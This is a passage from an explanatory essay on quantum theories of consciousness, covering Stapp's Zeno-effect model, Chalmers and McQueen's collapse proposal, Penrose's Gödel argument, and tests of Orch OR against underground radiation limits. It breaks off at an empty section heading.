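In a 2004 critique, the philosopher David Bourget argued that if the will worked through the Zeno effect, weakness of will would be everywhere, because the effect holds a "No" as firmly as a "Yes". Suppose someone tries to raise an arm and the first question has a 0.36 chance of a "Yes". The answer will be "No" in 64 cases out of 100, and asking again quickly will tend to keep the arm down. Stapp could say that the mind repeats a question quickly only after a "Yes", but the first "Yes" would still be a matter of chance. Stapp rejected Bourget's objections in a reply published the same year.

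*On a Model of Quantum Mechanics and the Mind* (2014) objects that a measurement needs physical equipment. To measure an electron's spin, an experimenter must first set up a magnet that separates "up" from "down", and no one can produce the magnet by thinking of the question. If some mechanism in the brain serves the same function as the magnet, then that mechanism, rather than the mind, seems to determine which question is answered.

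Danko Georgiev raised two further objections in 2012. The mind in Stapp's theory has no quantum state of its own, yet it acts on the brain as a measuring device would. Standard quantum mechanics contains nothing of this kind, and if we add one such mind, we could just as well attach any number of them to any object. Georgiev also cited a theorem that measurements of the kind Stapp describes can never lower a system's entropy, averaged over the possible answers. Entropy here measures how far a system has lost its quantum order. He concluded that the mind could not protect the brain from decoherence.

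Stapp accepted the theorem but gave three replies, which *Monte Carlo simulation of quantum Zeno effect in the brain* (2014) lists:

- Georgiev's example, the polarisation of a photon, is too simple to represent a brain.
- Georgiev used a version of quantum mechanics without collapse, which is essential to Stapp's theory.
- The mind does not need to slow decoherence in order to use the Zeno effect.

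The last reply is the most important. In *Decoherence, Quantum Zeno Effect, and the Efficacy of Mental Effort*, Stapp argues that repeated questions keep a brain's state from changing just as effectively after decoherence has turned it into a mixture of ordinary alternatives.

Georgiev then simulated the process, including collapse, with and without decoherence. The simulation represented the brain as an electron that could tunnel between several positions, as an electron might in the voltage sensor of a nerve cell's ion channel. The Zeno effect broke down over times longer than the decoherence time, and the electron began to jump at random between "Yes" and "No".

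We can see why without a simulation. Once the Yes and No states have begun to affect their surroundings differently, the risk of leaving the Yes state grows in proportion to time, no longer to its square. If the risk is 10 per cent over a second, asking a hundred evenly spaced questions divides it into intervals with a risk of 0.1 per cent each, and the total is still about 10 per cent. So Stapp is right that the mind need not slow decoherence, but it would have to ask its questions faster than decoherence acts, and there is no evidence that it does.

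### A property that resists superposition

Chalmers and McQueen explore, but do not endorse, the idea that consciousness causes collapse, and both have considerable sympathy for the many-worlds interpretation. They think Stapp's theory is complicated because it needs a separate, unexplained process to choose the questions. In their own model, consciousness always triggers collapse because it resists superposition.

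When someone reads the dial, the electron, the device, the eye and the early stages of vision all join the superposition. The superposition then reaches the brain activity that matches the person's experience, which would put the experience into a superposition of seeing 0 and seeing 1. Because experience resists superposition, it collapses to one of the two, with probabilities given by the Born rule. Everything entangled with it, including the electron, collapses as well.

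The philosopher David Albert argued against Wigner that "conscious" is too vague a word for a law of physics. Chalmers and McQueen therefore use integrated information theory, a mathematical theory of consciousness, as a working example. The theory had mixed results in the 2025 tests. Its quantity Φ ("phi") measures how far a system's effects on itself go beyond those of its parts. Φ is 1 for two units that copy each other's state at every step, and 0 for two unconnected units.

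The simplest model would make Φ itself resist superposition. Chalmers and McQueen reject this model with the example of someone in a dark room facing a screen in a superposition of blue and green. If seeing blue and seeing green have the same Φ, then Φ is not in a superposition of different values, so there is no collapse. They instead choose the Q-shape, the theory's mathematical description of the whole structure of an experience.

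Kent (2020), in *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness*, doubts that the example works for human beings. Brains are messy, and blue and green call up different memories and emotions, so the two experiences would almost certainly differ slightly in Φ, which might be enough for a quick collapse. Kent's point helps models based on Φ, such as the one in *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model* (2018). But Chalmers and McQueen have another reason to prefer Q-shape. If collapse depends only on Φ, the amount of someone's consciousness affects the world, but whether they see blue or green makes no difference.

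### The Zeno problem

Wigner's argument suggests a strict rule that consciousness can *never* be in a superposition. Chalmers and McQueen show that under this rule nobody could wake from a nap, and consciousness could never have arisen in the universe. Under the Schrödinger equation, a sleeping brain can wake only by passing through superpositions of "unconscious" and "conscious", in which "conscious" at first has a tiny amplitude. Under the strict rule, each of these superpositions would collapse at once, almost always back to "unconscious". This is the Zeno effect in the limit of infinitely many measurements, where the chance of staying unconscious is 1.

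They therefore let consciousness enter superpositions that are unstable, and adapt a theory by the physicist Philip Pearle in which collapse is gradual. Pearle compared it to two gamblers who start with $36 and $64. They toss a fair coin again and again, and each time the loser pays the winner a dollar, until one of them has everything. The first gambler wins 36 per cent of such games. In gradual collapse the squared amplitudes behave like the gamblers' money, which is why the results obey the Born rule. The general equation is

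dψ = [−iH dt + √λ (A − ⟨A⟩) dW − (λ/2)(A − ⟨A⟩)² dt] ψ.

Here ψ is the quantum state, and the term with H describes ordinary Schrödinger evolution. A is the property that resists superposition, ⟨A⟩ is its average value, dW is random noise, and λ sets the speed of collapse. If the state contains only one value of A, A − ⟨A⟩ is zero and no collapse occurs. The more the values differ, the faster the noise drives the state towards one of them. The last term keeps the total probability at 1. Chalmers and McQueen replace A with a set of quantities that describe the Q-shape.

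In this version, consciousness can begin. For a very long time the universe contains no consciousness and no collapses. When a superposition first includes a conscious creature, it usually collapses back to an unconscious state, but after enough chances one collapse produces a conscious state instead.

The drawback is that people must sometimes be in superpositions of different experiences. Double vision is not an example, because it is a single experience that people can report. Chalmers and McQueen suggest that such a superposition might be an unfamiliar kind of experience that no one can notice or describe, and they consider it a significant problem. Accepting these states also removes much of Wigner's original motivation, which was that they are absurd. The speed of collapse also needs careful adjustment, because the Zeno problem returns if collapse is too fast, and people will not see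 definite results if it is too slow.

### Tests

Experimenters can test whether a property resists superposition by trying to put an object into a superposition of different values of that property and looking for interference. They have seen interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms. This rules out fast collapse triggered by simple properties such as position, and makes the proposal hard to combine with the view that all matter is conscious.

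A quantum computer could test the version based on integrated information theory. A system of two units that copy each other has a different Q-shape when one unit is on than when both are off, though Φ is 1 in both cases. Experimenters would prepare a superposition of these two states. Finding the interference that standard quantum mechanics predicts would refute the combination of this theory with fast collapse. In 2016 researchers built a quantum gate that puts two units in a superposition of being swapped and not being swapped. This probably does not count as a test, because the units do not feed back into each other and so seem to have a Φ of 0.

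Chalmers and McQueen expect that quantum computers will produce superpositions of Q-shapes. Supporters could then say that consciousness requires a higher Φ, that collapse is slow, or that some other theory of consciousness is correct, so a single negative result would refute only one version of the proposal.

The most direct test would put a conscious person into a superposition. Interference would show that human consciousness does not cause collapse, at least not quickly. A lack of interference would be harder to interpret, because experimenters would have to show that decoherence could not fully account for it. A detailed simulation of a brain on a quantum computer might be easier to isolate, but if collapse depends on the biology of real brains, the simulation would not reveal it.

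Asking the simulated person what happened would not show whether a collapse had occurred. *The extended Wigner's friend, many- and single-worlds and reasoning from observation* (2026) considers quantum computers in the role of Wigner's friend and points out that their behaviour depends on their programming. A computer programmed to report a definite result will do so with or without a collapse.

In his 2026 article, Kent also suggests experiments on entangled particles in which people far apart watch the results directly. He estimates a probability of 0.2 that new physical laws connected with consciousness exist. But he acknowledges that known physics describes living creatures very well, so any new effect must be subtle.

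### What a critic of physicalism gains

Causal closure seems to leave non-physical experience with no effects, but experience would have effects if consciousness caused collapse. Chalmers and McQueen note that many physicists reject the proposal because it leads to dualism, while many philosophers reject this kind of dualism because it conflicts with physics. Neither reason counts for much against someone who accepts both dualism and the collapse proposal. Physiologists' failure to find special forces in the brain does not rule out the proposal either, since this kind of collapse would not look like an extra force.

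However, the proposal does not require dualism. A physicalist could identify consciousness with having a certain Q-shape and say that this physical property causes collapse. If experience and its physical correlate always occur together, no experiment could distinguish this view from dualism. Experimental confirmation of the proposal would therefore be a major discovery in physics, but it would not show that experience is non-physical.

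The causal role is also limited, because consciousness brings about one result or another but the Born rule fixes the probability of each. Chalmers and McQueen accept that zombies whose brain states caused collapse directly would behave just as we do, and would be just as likely to say "I am conscious". The proposal therefore does not answer William James's question of why feelings suit our needs so well. Feelings would have more influence only if conscious choices shifted the probabilities away from the Born rule. Chalmers and McQueen mention this option but do not find it attractive.

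In return, a critic has to accept a new law of collapse, a precise theory of which systems are conscious, and superpositions of experiences. Among the main rival interpretations, spontaneous-collapse theories also add a law of collapse, and the many-worlds view implies that people's experiences are constantly in superpositions. But none of the main rivals needs a theory of consciousness to say what happens in a measurement. Chalmers and McQueen answer that the existence of rivals cannot refute the proposal, since every interpretation of quantum mechanics has rivals. This is fair, but it gives no reason to choose the proposal over them. For now, the only people with much reason to prefer it are those who already believe that experience is non-physical and want it to have effects.

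## Penrose's argument that understanding cannot be computed

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose also connects consciousness with collapse, but in his theory collapse is a physical event that needs no observer. He reached this view partly by arguing, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), that mathematicians understand things no computer could work out, and that the brain must therefore use a physical process no computer can imitate. If he is right, Dennett is wrong to think that the brain produces consciousness by computation.

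### Gödel's theorem

An algorithm, such as long division, is a step-by-step procedure that a machine can follow without understanding it. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, and a machine can check whether each step of a derivation obeys the rules. For every formal system, some algorithm lists all its theorems. Conversely, logicians can turn any algorithm that lists mathematical statements into a formal system.

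A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite, and sound if everything it proves is true. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove every truth about whole numbers. For any such system F, he showed how to construct a true statement that F cannot prove, known as its Gödel sentence, or G(F):

1. Give every formula and every proof in F a number, so that statements about proofs become statements about numbers.
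2. Construct a sentence G(F) that amounts to "No number encodes a proof of G(F) in F".
3. If F proved G(F), some number would encode the proof. F could confirm this by calculation, so it would also prove the opposite of G(F) and be inconsistent.
4. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F).
5. In that case no number encodes such a proof, and G(F) is true.

The logician Martin Davis points out that an algorithm can turn a sentence of this kind into the claim that a certain equation has no whole-number solutions. A simple claim of the same form is that x² = 3y² + 2 has none. There are infinitely many pairs of numbers to try, but the claim can be proved because a square never leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The equation for G(F) is far longer, and F contains no proof that it has no solutions.

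Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent F also cannot prove its own consistency. Feferman explains in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that this is because G(F) is equivalent to the statement that F is consistent.

### The argument and its weakest step

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem in 1961 that minds are not machines. Penrose (1990) defends a version that runs roughly as follows:

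1. Suppose that mathematicians decide what is true by following a sound procedure F.
2. They can understand F and see that it is sound.
3. Anyone who sees that F is sound can also see that G(F) is true.
4. F cannot prove G(F).
5. So mathematicians can see a truth that F cannot prove, and F does not capture their insight.
6. The same reasoning applies to every F, so no algorithm captures their insight.

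Lucas had considered a single mathematician, who might follow an algorithm too complicated for anyone to know. Penrose instead considers the community of mathematicians, who convince one another by breaking proofs into simple, obvious steps. He finds it absurd that they should all be following rules whose validity none of them could ever recognise.

Davis and another logician, George Boolos, dispute step 2. They argue that we can see only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true. Mathematicians have good reason to think that elementary arithmetic is consistent, but the consistency of set theory, which can express almost all of mathematics, is less certain. Gottlob Frege trusted his system until June 1902, when a letter from Bertrand Russell showed him that it contained a contradiction. Boolos asks how we know that we are in a better position than Frege was before he received the letter.

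Penrose replies that anyone who relies on F to prove theorems already trusts it, and so must accept G(F) too. The step from F to G(F) is therefore as good as any other in mathematics, yet it lies outside F. This is true, but a computer can take the same step by adding G(F) to its axioms. Penrose points out that the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence, which people can also recognise as true if they trust F. But they can do this only for systems they understand well enough to trust, and they might not understand their own minds that well.

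Chalmers (1995) argues in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that if our reasoning were a sound system F, we would be able to prove "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true", but not that F is consistent. Davis and Boolos describe much the same position. Chalmers also doubts that we could recognise F as sound by inspecting it. F might be a simulation of an entire brain that takes in a statement and eventually answers "yes" or "no". Logicians could rewrite it as axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the brain.

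Penrose accepts that mathematicians might follow an unknowable algorithm, but he doesn't see how it could have evolved, because our ancestors needed to design mammoth traps, not settle questions that go beyond set theory. He thinks natural selection instead favoured a general ability to understand. That is plausible, but it supports his conclusion only if understanding is non-computable, which is what he set out to prove. Gödel was more cautious. In a 1951 lecture that Feferman quotes, he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or there are absolutely unsolvable problems about equations.

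### Errors and Platonism

Another response is to reject the assumption in step 1 that human reasoning is sound. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky observed that people believe false things, and that computer programs can too. Gödel's theorem does not limit an inconsistent system, which can prove anything, including its own Gödel sentence.

Penrose (1996) answers that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they can recognise in principle. He says that if mathematical reasoning were unsound even in principle, most of science would collapse too. But Minsky's point requires only that actual people fall short of the ideal. Penrose admits that it may seem "not unreasonable" that mathematicians could be computational even if the ideal they strive for is not. He then asks how they could come so close to it, which Dennett addresses in his reply.

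Feferman considers computational theories of the mind extremely implausible, but he says that Penrose's argument does not strengthen that opinion. He found several technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*, including a confusion between consistency and a stronger property. He did not think the errors undermined the argument, and Penrose accepted the corrections.

Feferman's more serious objection also concerns step 2. As a Platonist, Penrose believes that mathematical objects exist independently of us, and he thinks we recognise a system as sound by seeing that its axioms are true of those objects. Feferman finds this highly problematic for infinite sets. He adds that logicians can sometimes support a system's consistency instead by showing that it follows from the consistency of a system they have more reason to trust. Penrose replies that his argument needs only statements that a particular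 computation never stops, which are true or false whatever one thinks about infinite sets. This secures the meaning of G(F), but F itself may use axioms about infinite sets, and someone who doubts those axioms still has no reason to trust F.

### The strengthened argument

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose tries to do without the claim that mathematicians could inspect F and see that it is sound. The new argument is roughly this:

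1. Suppose that F captures all my methods of mathematical proof, whether or not I know that it does.
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F with the added statement "F captures my methods".
3. It follows from the supposition that G(F′) is true.
4. I worked this out by my own methods. If F captures those methods, F′ can work it out as well.
5. But by Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
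6. So F does not capture my methods.

Chalmers considers this argument much better than the earlier one, but he rejects the assumption in step 2 that I can be certain my methods are sound. He shows that such certainty leads to a contradiction even if the mind is *not* a computer. Let H be the sentence "I am not certain of H". If I were certain of H, it would be false, and I would be certain of a falsehood. Since my methods are sound, I am not certain of H. But this is what H states, so I have proved H and am certain of it. This reasoning involves no formal system, so Penrose cannot assume that the supposition about F causes the contradiction in his own argument.

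Penrose replies that the paradox disappears if the certainty covers only statements that a particular computation never stops, because H is not one of them. An ideal being that always answered such questions correctly could consistently believe in its own correctness, so trusting oneself need not be contradictory. But the being Penrose describes is not a computer, and we might be, so his reply does not show that human mathematicians are entitled to the same trust. Someone who thinks we are computers can accept that our methods are sound and deny that we could ever be certain of it.

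### Dennett's reply

Dennett (1989), in *Review of Penrose, The Emperor's New Mind*, questions whether the brain's algorithms have to be algorithms *for* finding mathematical truth. He makes the point with chess. Because the game is finite, a program could in principle play perfectly by tracing every possible continuation, but there are more of these than atoms in the universe. Real chess programs use heuristics, which are shortcuts that consider only some possibilities and sometimes fail. Nobody can prove that such a program will win, but Dennett says you could safely bet your life that the best ones would beat him. The following argument must therefore be invalid:

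1. This program is superb at achieving checkmate.
2. No practical algorithm is guaranteed to achieve checkmate.
3. So the program does not owe its success to an algorithm.

The program does follow an algorithm, but one for playing legal chess that happens to win very often. Dennett thinks that Penrose reasons in the same invalid way about mathematicians. Even if Penrose has proved that there is no algorithm for recognising mathematical truth, brains might still run many algorithms for staying alive that, as a by-product, are very good at recognising food, enemies, good arguments and mathematical truths. These algorithms might be right 999 times out of 1,000 even though nobody could prove that they would be.

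Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, so it does not apply to a brain that sometimes accepts falsehoods. Mathematicians who accept the Gödel sentence of a system need not have derived it from a fixed set of axioms. They may have recognised a type of argument that has worked before, and they will be right if the system is consistent.

Penrose answers that the mathematical community makes very few lasting mistakes, even on subjects that never mattered to anyone's survival. He thinks an approximate algorithm this good would have to be very complicated, whereas mathematical insights are simple at root. He can reasonably ask for an explanation of this reliability, but he is no longer offering a proof that the brain is not a computer. Part of the explanation may be that mathematicians write their arguments down and check each other's work, which makes the community more reliable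 than any of its members.

### Predictions about computers

Searle accepts that a computer could simulate a conscious person's brain without being conscious itself. Penrose goes further, saying that a computer could not even reproduce the person's outward behaviour. In the Turing test, an interrogator tries to tell a computer from a person through typed conversation. Penrose guessed in 1990 that no ordinary computer would properly pass it, "at least not in the foreseeable future". In 1996 he added that a computer-controlled robot could not keep up an easy, intelligent-sounding conversation, and that sensitive questioning would usually expose its lack of understanding.

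AI systems running on ordinary computers now hold such conversations, and in 2026 they also helped to solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) explains that the proof is 17 million lines of code that a computer can check, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial late suggestion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Such results count heavily against Penrose's predictions about what computers could do, and they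 fit Dennett's view that fallible procedures can discover mathematical truths. But they do not affect Penrose's logical argument. Gödel's theorem implies that a consistent system cannot prove its *own* Gödel sentence, not that a machine cannot find a derivation of the Riemann hypothesis from a set of axioms. Proving other statements cannot show whether human beings are limited in the same way as such a system.

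### From non-computability to new physics

Penrose's case for new physics builds on his conclusion about mathematicians:

1. Conscious understanding achieves something that no algorithm can.
2. Understanding depends on physical activity in the brain.
3. So some physical process in the brain is not computable.
4. The physics we already know does not seem to provide such a process.
5. So it probably lies in a gap in present physics, and the likeliest gap is the collapse of quantum states.

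A process can be non-computable without being random. An example would be a lamp that shines green on day *n* if the *n*th computer program eventually stops, and red if it runs for ever. Each day's colour is fixed, but Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Penrose suspects that the brain uses a law that is non-computable in this way.

Standard quantum mechanics does not provide a non-computable process. An ordinary computer can calculate how amplitudes change under the Schrödinger equation, although the work grows quickly with the size of the system. A system of 50 two-state parts has about a million billion amplitudes, and each further part doubles the number. A quantum computer can solve some problems much faster, but it computes no function that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of an ordinary computer, cannot, and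 Penrose agrees. The randomness in the Born rule does not help either. If a machine that tosses coins usually gives the right answer to a question, an ordinary machine can find that answer by working through every possible sequence of tosses.

Penrose therefore needs a new law of collapse, in which a non-computable rule selects one of the alternatives. He expects to find it in a future theory that unites quantum mechanics with gravity. Nobody has stated such a rule, and he calls his reasons for expecting one "far from conclusive". In a similar theory by the physicist Lajos Diósi, gravity also sets the rate of collapse, but the result is entirely random.

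Chalmers notes that readers who reject the arguments from Gödel's theorem have little reason to believe that physics is non-computable. They may still take Penrose's idea about gravity seriously, because he also supports it with the measurement problem, and experiments can test it whether or not he is right about mathematicians.

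## The Penrose–Hameroff theory and the tests of gravitational collapse

Penrose's proposal that gravity makes superpositions collapse by themselves is called objective reduction. In the 1990s, he and the American anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff built on it a theory of consciousness called orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR).

### Why gravity might cause collapse

In Einstein's general relativity, mass curves space and time. A ball on the left of a table curves them slightly differently from a ball on the right. If the ball is in a superposition of both places, there should also be a superposition of two differently curved space-times. But the Schrödinger equation describes how a state changes from one moment to the next, and there is no agreed way to match the moments in one space-time with those in the other. *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu,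 Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) summarises Penrose's point that the mathematical operation for moving a state forward in time is ill-defined for such a superposition.

In quantum mechanics the same operation defines a state's energy, so the energy of the superposition is uncertain too. Penrose treats the superposition like a radioactive nucleus, which has a slightly uncertain energy and a limited life. Its typical lifetime is

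τ = ħ/E,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two mass distributions. If the alternatives differ only in the object's position, E is the energy needed to pull two overlapping copies of the object apart against their gravitational attraction. For a superposition to last 25 milliseconds, E must be about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ divided by 0.025). For 10⁻⁷ seconds it must be about 10⁻²⁷ joules, or 250,000 times as much.

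Heavier objects therefore collapse faster. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, estimate that an isolated electron's superposition might last for thousands of years, while a cat's would collapse in far less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds. These times are averages, like the half-life of a radioactive substance.

Diósi had already reached the same formula by considering how precisely anyone could measure a gravitational field. Neither physicist derived it from an accepted theory. General relativity and quantum mechanics conflict, but most researchers hope to resolve this by changing the theory of gravity rather than quantum mechanics. Penrose's argument gives a reason to look for a failure of quantum mechanics in heavy objects, but only an experiment could show that it fails there.

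### From tubulin to a moment of experience

Hameroff suggested where in the brain such collapses might matter. Microtubules are hollow filaments, 25 nanometres across, that give cells their shape and act as tracks for transport. A neuron contains about a billion units of tubulin, the protein that forms them. According to Orch OR:

1. Each tubulin can be in two or more states, and in a superposition of them.
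2. Entanglement joins the superpositions of many tubulins, across many neurons, into a single quantum state.
3. Ordinary cell chemistry influences this state without making it collapse. This is the "orchestration".
4. When the superposition has lasted for about ħ/E, it collapses, and each tubulin is left in a definite state.
5. The collapse is a moment of conscious experience.
6. The resulting tubulin states affect whether neurons fire, and so what the person does.

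In Orch OR, collapse produces consciousness, the reverse of Wigner's view that consciousness causes collapse. Hameroff and Penrose accept that objective reduction would also happen in stones and puddles. They call each such event a moment of "proto-consciousness", which lacks the organisation of real experience. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* (Sergi, Messina and colleagues, 2025) repeats a comparison of these events to musicians each tuning their own instruments before a concert.

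The brain's superposition must also stay isolated from its surroundings. Otherwise air, water and other nearby matter become entangled with it, contribute most of E and cause it to collapse early. Hameroff and Penrose add that the surroundings would make the outcome random and so hide any non-computable influence on it.

The orchestration in step 3 is the vaguest part of the theory. Sergi and colleagues, who support Orch OR, list several processes that might be responsible, including calcium waves and proteins that attach to microtubules. But they found no theoretical or computational study of how calcium flows, synapses or the voltage across a cell's membrane would control the quantum states. They also acknowledge that nobody has shown that microtubules in different neurons are entangled.

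For step 6, Hameroff and Penrose cite recordings from the cortex of awake animals, in which the voltage that triggers a neuron varied considerably from one firing to the next. A standard model of the neuron predicts much less variation, and they suggest that microtubules account for the difference. The recordings are consistent with the model missing some factor, but they give no particular reason to think that microtubules supply it.

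### How many tubulins, and how fast?

Almost all of an atom's mass is in its nucleus, so E depends mainly on how far the nuclei move. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that when an electron in tubulin shifts by a nanometre, a nearby carbon nucleus moves by a few femtometres (millionths of a nanometre), roughly its own diameter.

Penrose and Hameroff originally chose a collapse time of 25 milliseconds to match the 40-hertz brain rhythms that some researchers associate with consciousness. McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, goes through the calculation, which gives about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in superposition, each of which would contribute about 2 × 10⁻⁴³ joules to E. Twenty neurons contain that many tubulins, but if only one in a thousand takes part, the superposition extends over about 20,000 neurons.

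In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose turned to much faster events, after Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan had reported that microtubules resonate at particular frequencies, some of them millions of cycles per second. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, give the new figures as 10⁻⁷ seconds and 10¹⁵ tubulins, about one in every 10,000 in the brain. A superposition that has to last only 10⁻⁷ seconds is more likely to escape decoherence, but a shorter τ requires a larger E, so about 50,000 times as many tubulins must be entangled as before.

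The change also made the collapses much faster than conscious perception, since seeing a scene takes several hundred milliseconds. Hameroff and Penrose answer that microtubules oscillating at slightly different frequencies produce slow beats, as two nearly identical musical notes do. Oscillations at 10,000,000 and 10,000,040 hertz would give a beat of 40 hertz. This could account for a slow brain rhythm, but the theory still has to explain how ten million collapses a second make up one steady view of a room.

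Other parts of the theory have changed too. Penrose and Hameroff's original paper, *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules*, allowed the superposition to grow for up to 500 milliseconds. Early versions identified the states of tubulin with different shapes of the protein. Later ones used the positions of electric charges within it, and in 2014 Hameroff and Penrose said they favoured magnetic states, such as the spins of electrons. They admitted that the effect of spin on the positions of nuclei is "less clear". If the nuclei don't move, E is practically zero, so the published tubulin counts don't automatically apply to the version they now prefer.

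Physics World also notes that the theory has been revised several times. In Mapping Ignorance's *On the quantum theory of consciousness*, a physicist calls the 2014 version even less believable than the first. The article cites Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues, who demand that the theory specify its quantum states exactly and explain how they become entangled and last long enough. Revising a theory in response to new measurements, such as Bandyopadhyay's, is normal. But the collapse time, the number of tubulins and the kind of state have all changed, so an experiment that counted against one version could easily fail to count against the next. The relation between τ and E has stayed the same throughout, which makes it the best target for a test.

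### The search for radiation

Nobody has yet put a heavy enough object into a superposition and timed its collapse, so physicists have looked for a side effect instead. Penrose proposed a lifetime for superpositions but, unlike Diósi, no equation for what happens during a collapse. In Diósi's model, random noise constantly and slightly jolts all particles, even in objects that are not in any noticeable superposition. The noise is "white", meaning equally strong at all frequencies. Charged particles radiate when jolted, so all ordinary matter should emit faint X-rays and gamma rays.

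The strength of the radiation depends on a cutoff length, R₀, the width over which the model spreads each particle's mass. A cutoff is necessary because a mass concentrated at a point would have infinite self-energy and collapse instantly. The radiation is proportional to 1/R₀³, so halving R₀ makes it eight times as strong.

Diósi first set R₀ to the size of a nucleus. Critics objected in 1990 that matter would then be detectably radioactive, and R₀ has since been a free parameter in Diósi's model, to be constrained by experiments. Penrose's approach has no free parameter, because he spreads the mass of a nucleus over the region where quantum mechanics allows it to be found. In a cold germanium crystal, this region is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres wide.

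Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for the glow in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, where 1.4 kilometres of rock block most cosmic rays. They surrounded a germanium detector, 8 centimetres across, with copper and lead, and collected data for about 62 days. For their apparatus, the model predicts 1.8 × 10⁻²⁹/R₀³ extra events, with R₀ in metres, or about 144,000 for Penrose's value of R₀. The detector recorded 576 events in the chosen energy range, compared with 506 predicted by a simulation of known radioactivity. They did not find the difference of 70 to be compelling evidence of collapse. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the data put R₀ above 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres with 95 per cent probability, which corresponds to at most about 114 events from collapse.

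Two larger experiments have since looked for the glow without finding it, which raised the limit. Arnquist, Avignone and colleagues (2022), in *A Search for Spontaneous Radiation from Wavefunction Collapse in the Majorana Demonstrator*, used germanium detectors built to look for a rare kind of radioactive decay. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, used a tank of liquid xenon built to look for dark matter. At the low energies they studied, radiation from an atom's electrons partly cancels radiation from its nucleus, and theirs was the first search to take this into account.

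| Experiment | Material and exposure | Photon energies (keV) | Lower limit on R₀ (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Sasso, 2021 | Germanium detector and shielding, 62 days | 1,000–3,800 | 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ m |
| Majorana, 2022 | Germanium, 37.5 kilogram-years | 19–100 | 8.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m |
| XENONnT, 2025 | Xenon, 1.16 tonne-years | 1–140 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ m |

The table uses Diósi's definition of E throughout. Arnquist and colleagues' corrected paper gives 2.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, but it defines E in a way that makes the predicted radiation 8π times as strong.

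### What the experiments excluded

Donadi and colleagues concluded that Penrose's proposal "in the present formulation, is ruled out". This was too broad. In 2026 several of the same physicists, including Diósi, stated more carefully that the Gran Sasso experiment excluded the combination of Diósi's white-noise dynamics with Penrose's way of fixing R₀. The exclusion is clear, because the lowest R₀ that the data allow is about eleven times Penrose's value.

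Diósi's dynamics can survive with a larger R₀, but only up to a limit, because collapse becomes too slow if the mass is spread too widely. Aprile and colleagues cite calculations that R₀ must be below about 10⁻⁷ metres if objects 10 micrometres in size are to collapse before a human eye could notice the superposition. That leaves a range from 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to roughly 10⁻⁷ metres. The dynamics could also survive if the noise is weaker at high frequencies, because matter would then emit fewer X-rays and gamma rays. Curceanu and colleagues insist that anyone who proposes this must specify the noise exactly, so that other experiments can test it.

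None of the three searches tested Penrose's lifetime formula, which by itself predicts no radiation. Penrose suggests that collapse acts retroactively. On this view, once the collapse has happened, it is true that the particle was never widely spread out, so it doesn't jump to one place and emits no radiation. McQueen finds the idea "mind-bending" but thinks it reasonable for Penrose to wait for better concepts, since the more exact collapse models have problems of their own. But retroactive collapse offers few predictions to check until someone gives it a precise mathematical form.

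### Consequences for Orch OR

*Collapsing a leading theory for the quantum origin of consciousness* (2022) reports that members of the Gran Sasso team applied their limit to Orch OR and found almost none of its scenarios plausible. McQueen gives their figures for one scenario, with a collapse time of 25 milliseconds. The number of tubulins needed rises from 2 × 10¹⁰ to 4 × 10²³, which would take 4 × 10¹⁷ neurons, while the brain has about 10¹¹.

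The number is so large because the nuclei move only a few femtometres, while R₀ is more than 20,000 times as long. Two copies of a nucleus, each spread over a width of R₀, overlap almost perfectly, so separating them takes almost no energy. The 10⁻⁷-second version would need even more tubulins because it requires a larger E.

McQueen correctly points out that Hameroff and Penrose never adopted Diósi's dynamics, so this result refutes a version of Orch OR that nobody held. But a similar difficulty arises without them. The original count of 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins treats a carbon nucleus as a ball with a radius of 2.5 femtometres. Penrose's own rule would spread the nucleus's mass over the range of positions it can occupy, and in germanium that range is about 2,000 times wider. If the figure for tubulin is similar, E falls by a factor of several billion and the count rises to at least 10²⁰, more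 than the roughly 10¹⁹ tubulins in the whole brain. This estimate is rough, and larger movements of the nuclei would reduce the count. But Hameroff and Penrose themselves say that a proper calculation of E has to include the spread of the nuclei.

McQueen also suggests that Orch OR could adopt a different collapse model, such as one descended from the theory of Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber. This option has narrowed too, because for the white-noise version of the best-studied such model, the XENONnT data exclude the parameter values that those three physicists originally proposed.

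### What a direct test would need

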